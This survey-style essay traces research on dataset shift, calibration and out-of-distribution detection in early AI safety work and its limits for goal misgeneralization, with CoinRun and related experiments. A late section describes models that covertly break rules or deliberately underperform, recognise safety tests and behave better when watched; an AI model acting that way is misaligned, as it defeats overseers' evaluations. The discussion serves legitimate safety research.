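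Methods that only rank answers can also perform differently from one task to another. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 69.9% on one task and 45.9% on another, which is no better than chance. These results suggest that a developer should test the method on the kind of question the model will receive. They don't measure how quickly the method gets worse as data shift, because the tests used separate tasks rather than increasingly shifted versions of one task.

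## How AI safety researchers used this work, 2015 to 2017

Starting in 2015, a small group of researchers concerned with accidents and long-term risks from AI used these methods and added some of their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems for this group, including robustness to distributional change, the paper's term for dataset shift.

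### Distributional change in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh cleaning products that worked on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues worried most about errors that nobody notices. An agent that controls a power grid might confidently but wrongly conclude that a region needs more power, and overload the grid. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a vision system that confirms a route is clear, can also fail silently.

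AI safety researchers set two aims for a model that receives inputs from a new distribution with few or no labels. It should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or get help from a person. Reweighting and domain adaptation serve the first aim, while out-of-distribution detectors and calibrated confidence help with the second.

Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new distribution, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. The assumption allows any distribution of new inputs, so unlabelled inputs cannot show that it is false. Other assumptions, such as label shift, are easier to test because they restrict the inputs. In the earlier spam example, the word "prize" occurs in 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Under label shift, it must occur in between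 10% and 90% of messages in any new inbox, whatever the share of spam. If it occurs in 95%, the developer can tell that the assumption is false without labelling any messages.

Amodei and colleagues thought that using a model family flexible enough to contain the true relation could help but would not fully solve the problem. With finite data, even a learner that considers every possible computer program can only choose among programs up to some length, and the true relation may need a longer one.

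They were more interested in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and few or none about the rest. Their example is a linear regression:

$$y = w \cdot x + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0$$

The noise v must average zero at every input, but it can otherwise have any shape and be larger for some inputs than for others. This is enough to learn w from the training data, and the same w minimizes squared error however the distribution of x changes. The example still assumes that the average relation is linear and stays the same for new inputs, so it relaxes assumptions about noise more than assumptions about shift. Economists had developed many tools of this kind since the 1940s. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the tools might work only in simple situations or give only very cautious predictions.

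"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discusses what a system should do after it detects a problem. Asking a person may take too long, and it may be unclear what to ask. An agent that can act has other options, such as moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear clearly or testing a dangerous chemical reaction on a small scale.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed several experiments on distributional shift. The main one was to train a leading speech recogniser on a standard dataset and make its confidence well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if it transcribed that speech poorly. This had to be done without harming its performance on the original data. The paper also proposed finding one method to estimate a model's performance on new distributions across many tasks, and building an environment where an agent has to interpret speech and respond to its own estimated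 transcription errors. Image classifiers did not stay well calibrated on shifted data in Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison.

### Estimating error without labels

A model's error rate cannot be estimated from unlabelled data without further assumptions. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed that it can be estimated when three parts of the input give independent evidence about the class. Predictions from the three parts are probably right if they usually agree, but some of them must be wrong if they often disagree.

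A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that three classifiers each choose between two classes, that classifier i is right with probability p_i whichever class is correct, and that their errors are independent. Let a_ij be the share of inputs on which classifiers i and j agree. Then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The agreement rates need no labels, and three of them are enough to find the three unknown accuracies. For example,

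$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Classifier 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3.

However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate this problem with a model that tells the digit 0 from the digit 1. If the meanings of the two labels were swapped after training, no amount of unlabelled data could reveal it. They therefore estimate the lowest error that any relabelling of the classes would give, which they call the "optimistic risk". It equals the true risk only if the model's predictions still match the correct labels on average.

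Statisticians had used agreement in this way since 1979, mostly to estimate error rates. Steinhardt and Liang extended the idea to losses such as the negative log likelihood, which depend on the predicted probabilities. One model that fits their assumptions has three networks, each of which receives one part of the input, x₁, x₂ or x₃. The model adds their scores f_v(x_v, y) for each class and applies a softmax. Its expected loss on the new distribution is

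$$R = \mathbb{E}[A(x)] - \sum_{j} \pi_j \sum_{v=1}^{3} \mathbb{E}\big[f_v(x_v, j) \mid y = j\big]$$

Here A(x) is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax's denominator, which needs no labels, and π_j is the frequency of class j. The method finds the remaining terms as follows:

1. Run the unlabelled inputs through the three networks and record every class score.
2. Multiply the scores from different networks together, in pairs and in threes, and average the products over the inputs.
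3. Solve for the class frequencies and for the average scores that each network gives when each class is correct. Independence makes the averaged products simple functions of these unknowns.
4. Match the recovered classes to the labels in the way that gives the lowest loss, then compute R.

The number of inputs required grows with the number of classes (in practice, roughly as the cube of that number), but not with the size of the input or the model. The training and test distributions can be completely different, and p(y|x) can change.

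Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on altered MNIST digits. They built each image from three random images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so that the independence assumption would hold. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then changed the pixels' brightness by increasing amounts, according to their distance from the centre. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method estimated the loss accurately across the whole range of distortion.

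They also used the method to retrain the model without new labels. The retrained model did worse than the original on slightly distorted images, but much better as the distortion grew. Its performance stayed close to that of a model trained on labelled images from the new distribution.

The experiment shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but real photographs rarely divide into three independent parts. Steinhardt and Liang called the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their approach. When the assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong. If three classifiers are each right 60% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every input, and the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 100%.

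### Learners that answer only when they know

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI, proposed eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). One was "inductive ambiguity identification", or recognising inputs whose correct label the training data does not determine.

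Ambiguity in this sense differs from unfamiliarity. Suppose every training photograph of a dog shows grass and every one of a cat shows a sofa. A rule that recognises animals and a rule that recognises backgrounds fit these photographs equally well, but they would label a photograph of a cat on grass differently. That photograph is therefore ambiguous, although cats and grass are both familiar. An ideal learner would ask a person for the label.

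An existing framework called "knows what it knows" made this idea precise. At each step, the learner must either give an accurate arnswer or output "don't know" and then receive the correct answer. It may output "don't know" only a limited number of times. The simplest algorithm starts with a finite list of rules, one of which is right. It answers if all the remaining rules agree, and outputs "don't know" if they disagree. Each correct answer it receives eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with eight rules outputs "don't know" at most seven times and never gives a wrong answer.

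Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a talk at a Future of Life Institute workshop, presented a version for a much larger set of rules. It learns to translate questions such as "What is the population of Texas?" into database queries. A rule here is a table M that specifies how much each word contributes to each symbol in the query. If S contains the word counts of the training questions and T the symbol counts of their queries, the rules that fit the data are

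$$C = \{M \ge 0 : SM = T\}$$

For example, suppose that "population" and "Texas" occur only together in the training questions. The data then don't determine which word produces which symbol. The system can still translate a new question that contains both words, because every rule in C gives the same total. If a question contains only "Texas", the rules give different totals and the system outputs "don't know".

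C, the set of rules that fit the data, is usually infinite, but the system needs to check only two rules drawn from it at random. Because the output is a linear function of the rule M, the two will almost certainly disagree on any question whose output varies across C. This resembles measuring disagreement in a deep ensemble, except that here, if the two rules agree, all the rules that fit the data almost certainly agree too.

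The guarantee of correct answers holds wherever the test questions come from. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani considered this important because a model that errs on 1% of inputs may be unsafe even if that figure is right. An agent searching for the highest score, or an adversary searching for the lowest, could end up in that 1%. Ordinary test error and most of the detectors and calibration methods developed before 2018 measure performance on inputs that nobody has selected in this way.

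The guarantee instead requires that the set of rules the learner considers include one that fits every example without error. A larger set is more likely to contain such a rule, but its rules agree less often. If the set contains every possible assignment of labels to inputs, the remaining rules disagree about every new input and the learner never answers. Large neural networks come close to this extreme because they can fit almost any labels. The method therefore suits problems where the designer can justify a narrow set of rules.

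### The distributional-shift test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned several safety problems into small computer games. In their test of distributional shift, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. It trains on a single map and is then tested on maps where the safe passage through the lava has moved by one cell.

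Leike and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to reach the goal on the training map but did badly on the altered maps. This is unsurprising, because an agent that always sees the same map can memorise a route without learning that lava is dangerous. They described two ways to succeed. An agent could observe where the lava is and react to it, or it could learn a path in training that stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change to the map does no harm.

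The game tests whether an agent performs well after a change. The agent cannot ask for help or decline to act, so the game does not test whether it can detect that it may perform badly.

### What the 2015 grants paid for

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it planned to give about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. According to Communications of the ACM, proposals had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. Work on near-term problems could qualify if it was likely to be a first step toward long-term solutions.

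At least three of the projects dealt with dataset shift or confidence. The largest grant identified among them, $255,160, went to Percy Liang at Stanford. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) lists as results of his project the papers on unsupervised risk estimation and on answering only when all rules agree. Fuxin Li's project aimed to estimate a deep network's confidence from how far an input lies from the data on which the network works well, so that a robot could avoid dangerous movements based on unreliable predictions.

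Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 to study "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that Dietterich's team first tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a stated rate, such as 95%. It worked very well when all test inputs belonged to known classes. When the team added new classes, random forests (collections of decision trees) became more confident in wrong labels as the training data grew. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures from the computer game NetHack showed a similar effect.

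In 2018, the team published a way to set a detector's threshold without labelled examples of the new classes. The method requires an unlabelled sample from the place where the detector will be used and an estimate of the share of new objects in that sample. Suppose that 10% of the sample is new objects, and that a threshold flags 5% of the known objects and 14% of the whole sample. The flagged known objects make up 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, of the sample. The other 9.5% must be new objects, so the detector catches 95% of the new objects.

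If the user overestimates the share at 20%, the same calculation gives a detection rate of only 50%. The user then chooses a stricter threshold than necessary, which causes more false alarms but no more missed new objects. The team could therefore guarantee, with high probability, that a detector would find 99% of the new objects as long as the estimated share was not too low. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a weak detector could meet it by flagging almost everything.

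### What the citations show

The two groups of researchers cited each other, but unevenly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues cited Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout as a way to estimate uncertainty in reinforcement learning, and they also cited an early paper on domain-adversarial networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* twice in the opening paragraph of their paper on the softmax baseline, once on silent failures and once to say that detecting errors is "of great concern to AI Safety". They also cited Steinhardt and Liang in a technical footnote. Liang, Li and Srikant cited *Concrete Problems* in their paper on ODIN.

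Guo and colleagues' paper on calibration and Gal and Ghahramani's paper on dropout cite no work on AI risk. The calibration paper is better evidence that this research was separate from AI safety, because it appeared a year after *Concrete Problems*. Gal and Ghahramani first released their paper in 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems*.

The pattern suggests that work on unfamiliar inputs had more contact with AI safety than work on calibration or Bayesian networks did, but four papers are too few to establish this. Contact also may not appear in a reference list. Steinhardt and Liang's paper cites no work on AI risk either, although an AI safety grant supported it and Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Nor does a citation in an opening paragraph show that concern about advanced AI influenced the method.

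Grants and meetings are more direct evidence of contact between the two fields. Dario Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed the 2015 proposals. Steinhardt ran a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference in June 2016, and Dietterich's team spoke at a series of talks that MIRI organised. But the same few people appear repeatedly, so the contact may not have extended far into either field. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and not much focused on modern machine learning.

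### Whether this counts as safety research

Researchers have disagreed about whether work on dataset shift and calibration reduces the risks from advanced AI or is only ordinary engineering. In a 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt argued that some problems in current systems would also matter for far more capable ones. Amodei and colleagues expected empirical work on practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They also thought that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation.

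Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) developed this view in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes detecting unusual inputs and making a model's confidence accurate, so that operators learn of hazards in time to respond.

The opposing argument is that companies would do this work anyway. A company that sells speech recognition wants reliable confidence estimates whatever its views on AI risk, and Amodei and colleagues noted that their speech experiment would have obvious practical value. If reliability also improves as models become more capable, safety research funding would achieve more elsewhere.

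Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the 2015 grants, came to share part of this concern. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff wrote that they had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. They did not name any projects, so this was not a judgement on the detection and robustness grants in particular. Open Philanthropy also thought that Steinhardt's workshop had benefited the field, that four projects seemed especially useful for the field's growth, and that nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme.

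In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. The team included Hendrycks, who had written the softmax baseline and the 2021 list of problems. The team combined language models' scores on standard tests into a single measure of general capability, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, and Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should concentrate on properties that do not improve with capability alone.

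Among measures of calibration, the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, correlated closely with capability, while calibration error hardly did. A researcher using the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" by training a more capable model, even if the model's confidence matched its accuracy no better than before.

The evidence from image models on whether robustness comes with capability is also mixed. Abe and colleagues found that models that perform better on ordinary data mostly perform better on shifted data too, which supports the idea. But the larger networks of 2017 were more accurate and worse calibrated than earlier ones. Post-training can also make a language model more useful but less well calibrated.

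Researchers cannot decide what to work on from correlations with capability alone. Ren and colleagues compared existing models, so even a strong correlation in their results cannot show whether a property will become good enough before people rely on it. A weak correlation shows only that a problem will probably not go away as models become more capable, and some such problems matter little.

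## What these methods can and cannot do about goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They contrasted it with a loss of skill, in which the agent does nothing sensible. For example, a delivery robot that has lost its skills in an unfamiliar house might bump into the furniture, while one with the wrong goal might avoid the furniture and take the parcel to the wrong room. Goal misgeneralization may be the worse failure, because a capable agent can bring about harmful situations that an incompetent one would never reach.

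*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralization can occur even if the goal is perfectly specified. The agent scores poorly on the designer's own reward once the setting changes, whereas an agent with a badly specified reward does something unintended that still scores highly.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment: that the agent is pursuing some reward R, or that it is a "device" d, a fixed set of reactions with no goal:

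$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\, \eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\, \eta(d)$$

Here η gives the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. The definition was checked on artificial paths through a small grid. The probability of the goal-directed explanation was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the other experiments the goal was judged from the agent's behaviour.

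### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable location.

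The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had always been there in training, so moving right had always led to it, and moving right seems to have been easier to learn than getting the coin. The variety of the training levels did not prevent this because the coin's position never varied.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and a larger share reduced this error further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, since an agent with the wrong goal can appear to have the right one if the coin is in its path.

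The agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the final wall, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor kept moving to the right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

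*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to learning systems in general. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert visited them in the right order, so the agent earned a high reward by following it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected penalties. The training data had been equally consistent with the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order and the goal of following the partner.

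### What the earlier methods would do in CoinRun

Importance weighting can help only if some training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. If this is true of 2% of the 100,000 training levels and all the test levels, those training levels get a weight of 50 and the others get 0, so the effective sample size is 2,000. But ordinary training already worked much better at 2% than at 0%, so weighting would be most useful when such levels are even rarer. The designer would also need test levels to estimate the weights, or would have to know that the coin's position matters.

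Domain-adversarial training might make the problem worse. It favors features that look the same in training and test levels, and a network can learn such features by leaving out the coin's position. These features would still predict the reward perfectly in training. The failure would appear only in λ, the term of the domain adaptation bound that nobody can estimate without test labels.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss a moved coin, because the agent has seen the coin, the platforms and the enemies many times before and only their arrangement is new. The same detector may flag a new background colour that makes no difference to the task. In the spheres example, the image contains even less to detect, since the new partner can look and move like the old one, and the penalties would be a clearer warning than the image.

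Temperature scaling would not help either, because a temperature fitted on levels with the coin at the end stays the same when the coin moves. Refitting it on test levels could correct only the average confidence, because changing the temperature adds no information about where the coin is.

Ensembles help only if their members have learned different goals. If three networks move right and two go to the coin, their disagreement is a useful warning. But Langosco and colleagues reported that the wrong goal appeared consistently across training runs with different random starting points, so an ensemble of such networks would agree on the wrong action. MC dropout has the same problem because it compares versions of a single trained network.

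The work on ambiguity identification comes closest to addressing goal misgeneralization, because it identifies which rules remain consistent with the training data. A learner that kept both "get the coin" and "reach the end" as candidate rules would detect that they require different actions when the coin is behind the agent. An ordinary neural network does not keep a list of candidate rules, and it is hard to write one for a complicated task.

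### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several detectors on CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and another, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The mentor chose the next action whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold.

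Five of the uncertainty scores came from the agent's action probabilities, including the maximum softmax probability, the highest logit and the entropy. Two others came from applying Deep SVDD to the raw image and to the agent's internal features. Deep SVDD learns what normal data look like and scores how far a new input departs from them. Trinh and colleagues set all the thresholds from training levels, so the methods used no information about the test. They compared methods at equal rates of asking for help, because asking more often can always improve a method's results.

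Every method improved on an agent that never asked. The five scores based on action probabilities did not differ significantly from one another, and Deep SVDD beat all five when it used the agent's features. But an agent that asked at random moments also clearly beat the five scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD.

The timing of the requests suggests why. With the action-based scores, the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. An agent whose goal is to reach the end has no reason to be unsure on the way there, so its uncertainty rises only when it arrives and the level does not finish. Random requests are spread over the whole level, which gives the mentor more chances to steer the agent while the coin is still ahead.

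To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which a real user could not do. Both did far better than the other methods, including random asking. The first, which received the raw image, asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second, which received the agent's internal features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

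The second system's high score is therefore no evidence that it detected the coin. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all, in which case no detector could recover it from them. In Balachandran's experiments with documents, by contrast, the network contained the information but the detectors did not use it, so a more sensitive detector might have helped. The evidence about the coin is indirect, and training a simple classifier to locate the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

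### Learning several possible goals

Another approach is to work out which goals fit the training data and then find out which one the designer meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, did this with an algorithm called ACE:

1. Train on levels with the coin at the end, and record which situations gave a reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and save the images from the first 50 steps of each.
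3. Find two reward functions that both fit the training levels but differ on the new images. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image for each function and ask which is correct.
5. Train on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as the reward.

A second version trained on the average of the two functions instead of asking the person. The table shows how often each agent got the coin. The standard and ACE agents were each tested on 50,000 new levels.

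| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows that a success rate can be misleading here. The standard agent got the coin on most levels, but it beat random rightward movement by less than 4 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues attribute that lead to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also describe a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

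One answer from a person was enough because only two possibilities were left, as in Zhao and colleagues' domain adaptation example, which a single labelled target point could settle. A realistic task might leave hundreds, and the right one might not be among them. ACE also had access to the new levels before the test, and some of its advantage may come from the extra practice there. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper comes from the company that owns it, so outside researchers cannot easily check the result.

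Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of the person. Their agent, a mouse, learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a region around the upper right corner, and they varied the size of that region. Two thirds of the way through training, they described the task to GPT-4, showed it examples of the mouse's behaviour and asked what could go wrong elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

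They then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and asked GPT-4 to choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for the rest of the mouse's training, in the original mazes. The mouse did better on the test mazes for seven of the region sizes and about as well as before for three. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the same square, because the original mazes then gave it no way to apply the new reward differently.

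GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a given path reached the cheese. An overseer may therefore be able to correct a goal without being able to do the task. It still has to recognise success, which is easy when the goal is to reach cheese and harder when it is to produce a long piece of research or a large computer program.

### Finding the rare levels that matter

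Standard training can teach an agent the wrong goal if too few training levels are "distinguishing", meaning that an agent pursuing the wrong goal would do badly on them. The share needed varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured it in three grid-based games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In two of the games, standard training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough.

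Their theory explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore produce this agent. A test on ordinary levels would hardly reveal the difference, but if every level the agent faces in use is distinguishing, it could lose up to 1 on each.

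Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. An adversary keeps choosing levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese far from the corner. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. Training this way has much the same effect as importance weighting, but the agent's failures determine which levels are emphasized, so the designer needs no sample of test levels.

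Real adversaries are imperfect. Two methods were tested, one that replays levels with high regret and one that also edits them to make new ones. In one game, where the cheese was usually in a corner, 1% distinguishing levels were enough for every version of these methods to prevent the failure, but not for standard training. The most advanced version prevented it in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But that version calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible outside a simple game.

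The practical versions replaced the best possible return on a level with the highest return the agent had ever achieved on it. Suppose the best possible return is 1 but the agent has never done better than 0.3 and still averages 0.3. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.7, so the adversary passes over a level the agent needs to train on. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than standard training.

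If no distinguishing levels exist at the start, the approach works only when the edits can create some. It also needs a correct reward on those levels, which may be hard to provide for advanced systems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns from an engineer's labels for computer code. Even if every label is correct, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. The two differ only on code that would fool the engineer, so the engineer cannot supply the label that would separate them.

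### What counts as a new distribution for a language model

The training distribution is easy to identify in CoinRun, but much less clear for a language model trained on a large part of the internet and then in several further stages. Almost any request resembles something in the model's pretraining data, but it can still be new relative to the much smaller set of examples used to train the model to behave as an assistant.

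*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. Models that learn about safety mainly from multiple-choice questions may associate safe answers with a particular style of answer, and then give unsafe answers to open-ended questions. Both kinds of question are common on the internet, so a detector based on the pretraining data would not flag either as unusual. The shift is from situations in which training checked the model's behaviour to situations in which it did not.

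A detector built only on examples from the later stages of training would flag many harmless requests, because those examples cover a tiny share of what users ask. To be useful, it would have to pick out the differences from those examples that change which goal the model pursues, and the developer does not know which ones do.

A language model's goal can also be hard to identify. In the forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one participant said that language models in strange circumstances still looked competent in some ways but behaved too oddly for the researchers to attribute any simple goal to them. The definition by Langosco and colleagues assumes that such a goal exists.

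### When the model knows and the overseer does not

The detectors of 2016 and 2017 were meant to alert a person when the data had changed. In CoinRun, the researchers knew that the coin had moved, but the agent apparently did not detect the change. A capable language model may recognise what kind of situation it is in without its overseer knowing that it has. For example, it may recognise a safety test that its developers intended to look like ordinary use.

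In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

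Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 20% of those it classifies as real use. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. If it also classifies all real use correctly, its rate in real use is 20%. The test inputs may look ordinary to the overseer, in which case the overseer's detector would not detect a shift.

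In 2011, Torralba and Efros made a game of guessing which dataset an image came from. A model that recognises a test is similarly identifying the source of its input. A model that has learned to behave well and one that has learned to behave well only when tested will act the same on every input that developers check, so checking more inputs of the same kind cannot distinguish them. More realistic tests would help, but so far developers have mostly measured whether a model recognises a test by reading what it writes, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

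### Whether research on dataset shift carries over

Liu, Tang and colleagues argue that the connection between dataset shift and alignment is mathematical. They divide the features of an input X into content features C(X), whose relation to the output Y is the same in every environment, and environmental features Z(X), whose relation to Y changes:

$$P(Y \mid C(X), e_i) = P(Y \mid C(X), e_j) \ \text{for all } i, j, \qquad P(Y \mid Z(X), e_i) \ne P(Y \mid Z(X), e_j) \ \text{for some } i, j$$

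In the earlier example of dogs photographed on grass and cats on sofas, the animal is the content and the background is the environment. Liu, Tang and colleagues treat predicting from the content as the intended objective and predicting from the environment as the one the system learned. On this view, relying on the spurious correlation between dogs and grass is a failure of "inner alignment", the match between the training objective and what the system pursues. They conclude that methods for removing such correlations could also improve alignment.

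Invariant learning methods look for features whose relation to the output is the same in several training environments. In CoinRun, a developer could treat levels with the coin at the end as one environment and levels with the coin placed randomly as another. Reaching the end predicts the reward in the first but not in the second, so the method would reject that feature. If the coin is at the end in every training environment, reaching the end and reaching the coin are equally invariant, and the method can't separate them. It therefore needs levels with the coin elsewhere, just as ordinary training does, although it may make better use of them. Langosco and colleagues thought that invariant learning might help, and they described earlier research on generalization as largely complementary to their own.

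The opposing view is that a competent system with a wrong goal is a different problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that scores the outcomes. Improving the predictions would normally make the agent more reliable in new settings. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions help it plan more effectively for the wrong outcome. Standard methods for improving generalization may therefore be useless or harmful.

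The experiments suggest that the harm depends on how far the agent's goal conflicts with the designer's. In CoinRun, an agent with the wrong goal was slightly more likely to hit the coin, as the designer intended, if it was better at reaching the end of the level. In the spheres example, an agent that followed its partner more accurately would have collected more penalties. A developer who measured only whether the agent kept its skills would have seen an improvement in both cases.

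It is also uncertain how often the distinction matters. In the same forum discussion, another participant suggested that systems would not usually stay so competent in strange circumstances. The person replying agreed about the systems of the time, but not about future ones that would be more general and capable. If so, research on dataset shift covered most of early systems' failures, because those systems tended to lose their skills as soon as the setting changed. As systems keep more of their skills in unfamiliar settings, a larger share of the remaining failures will involve the goal.
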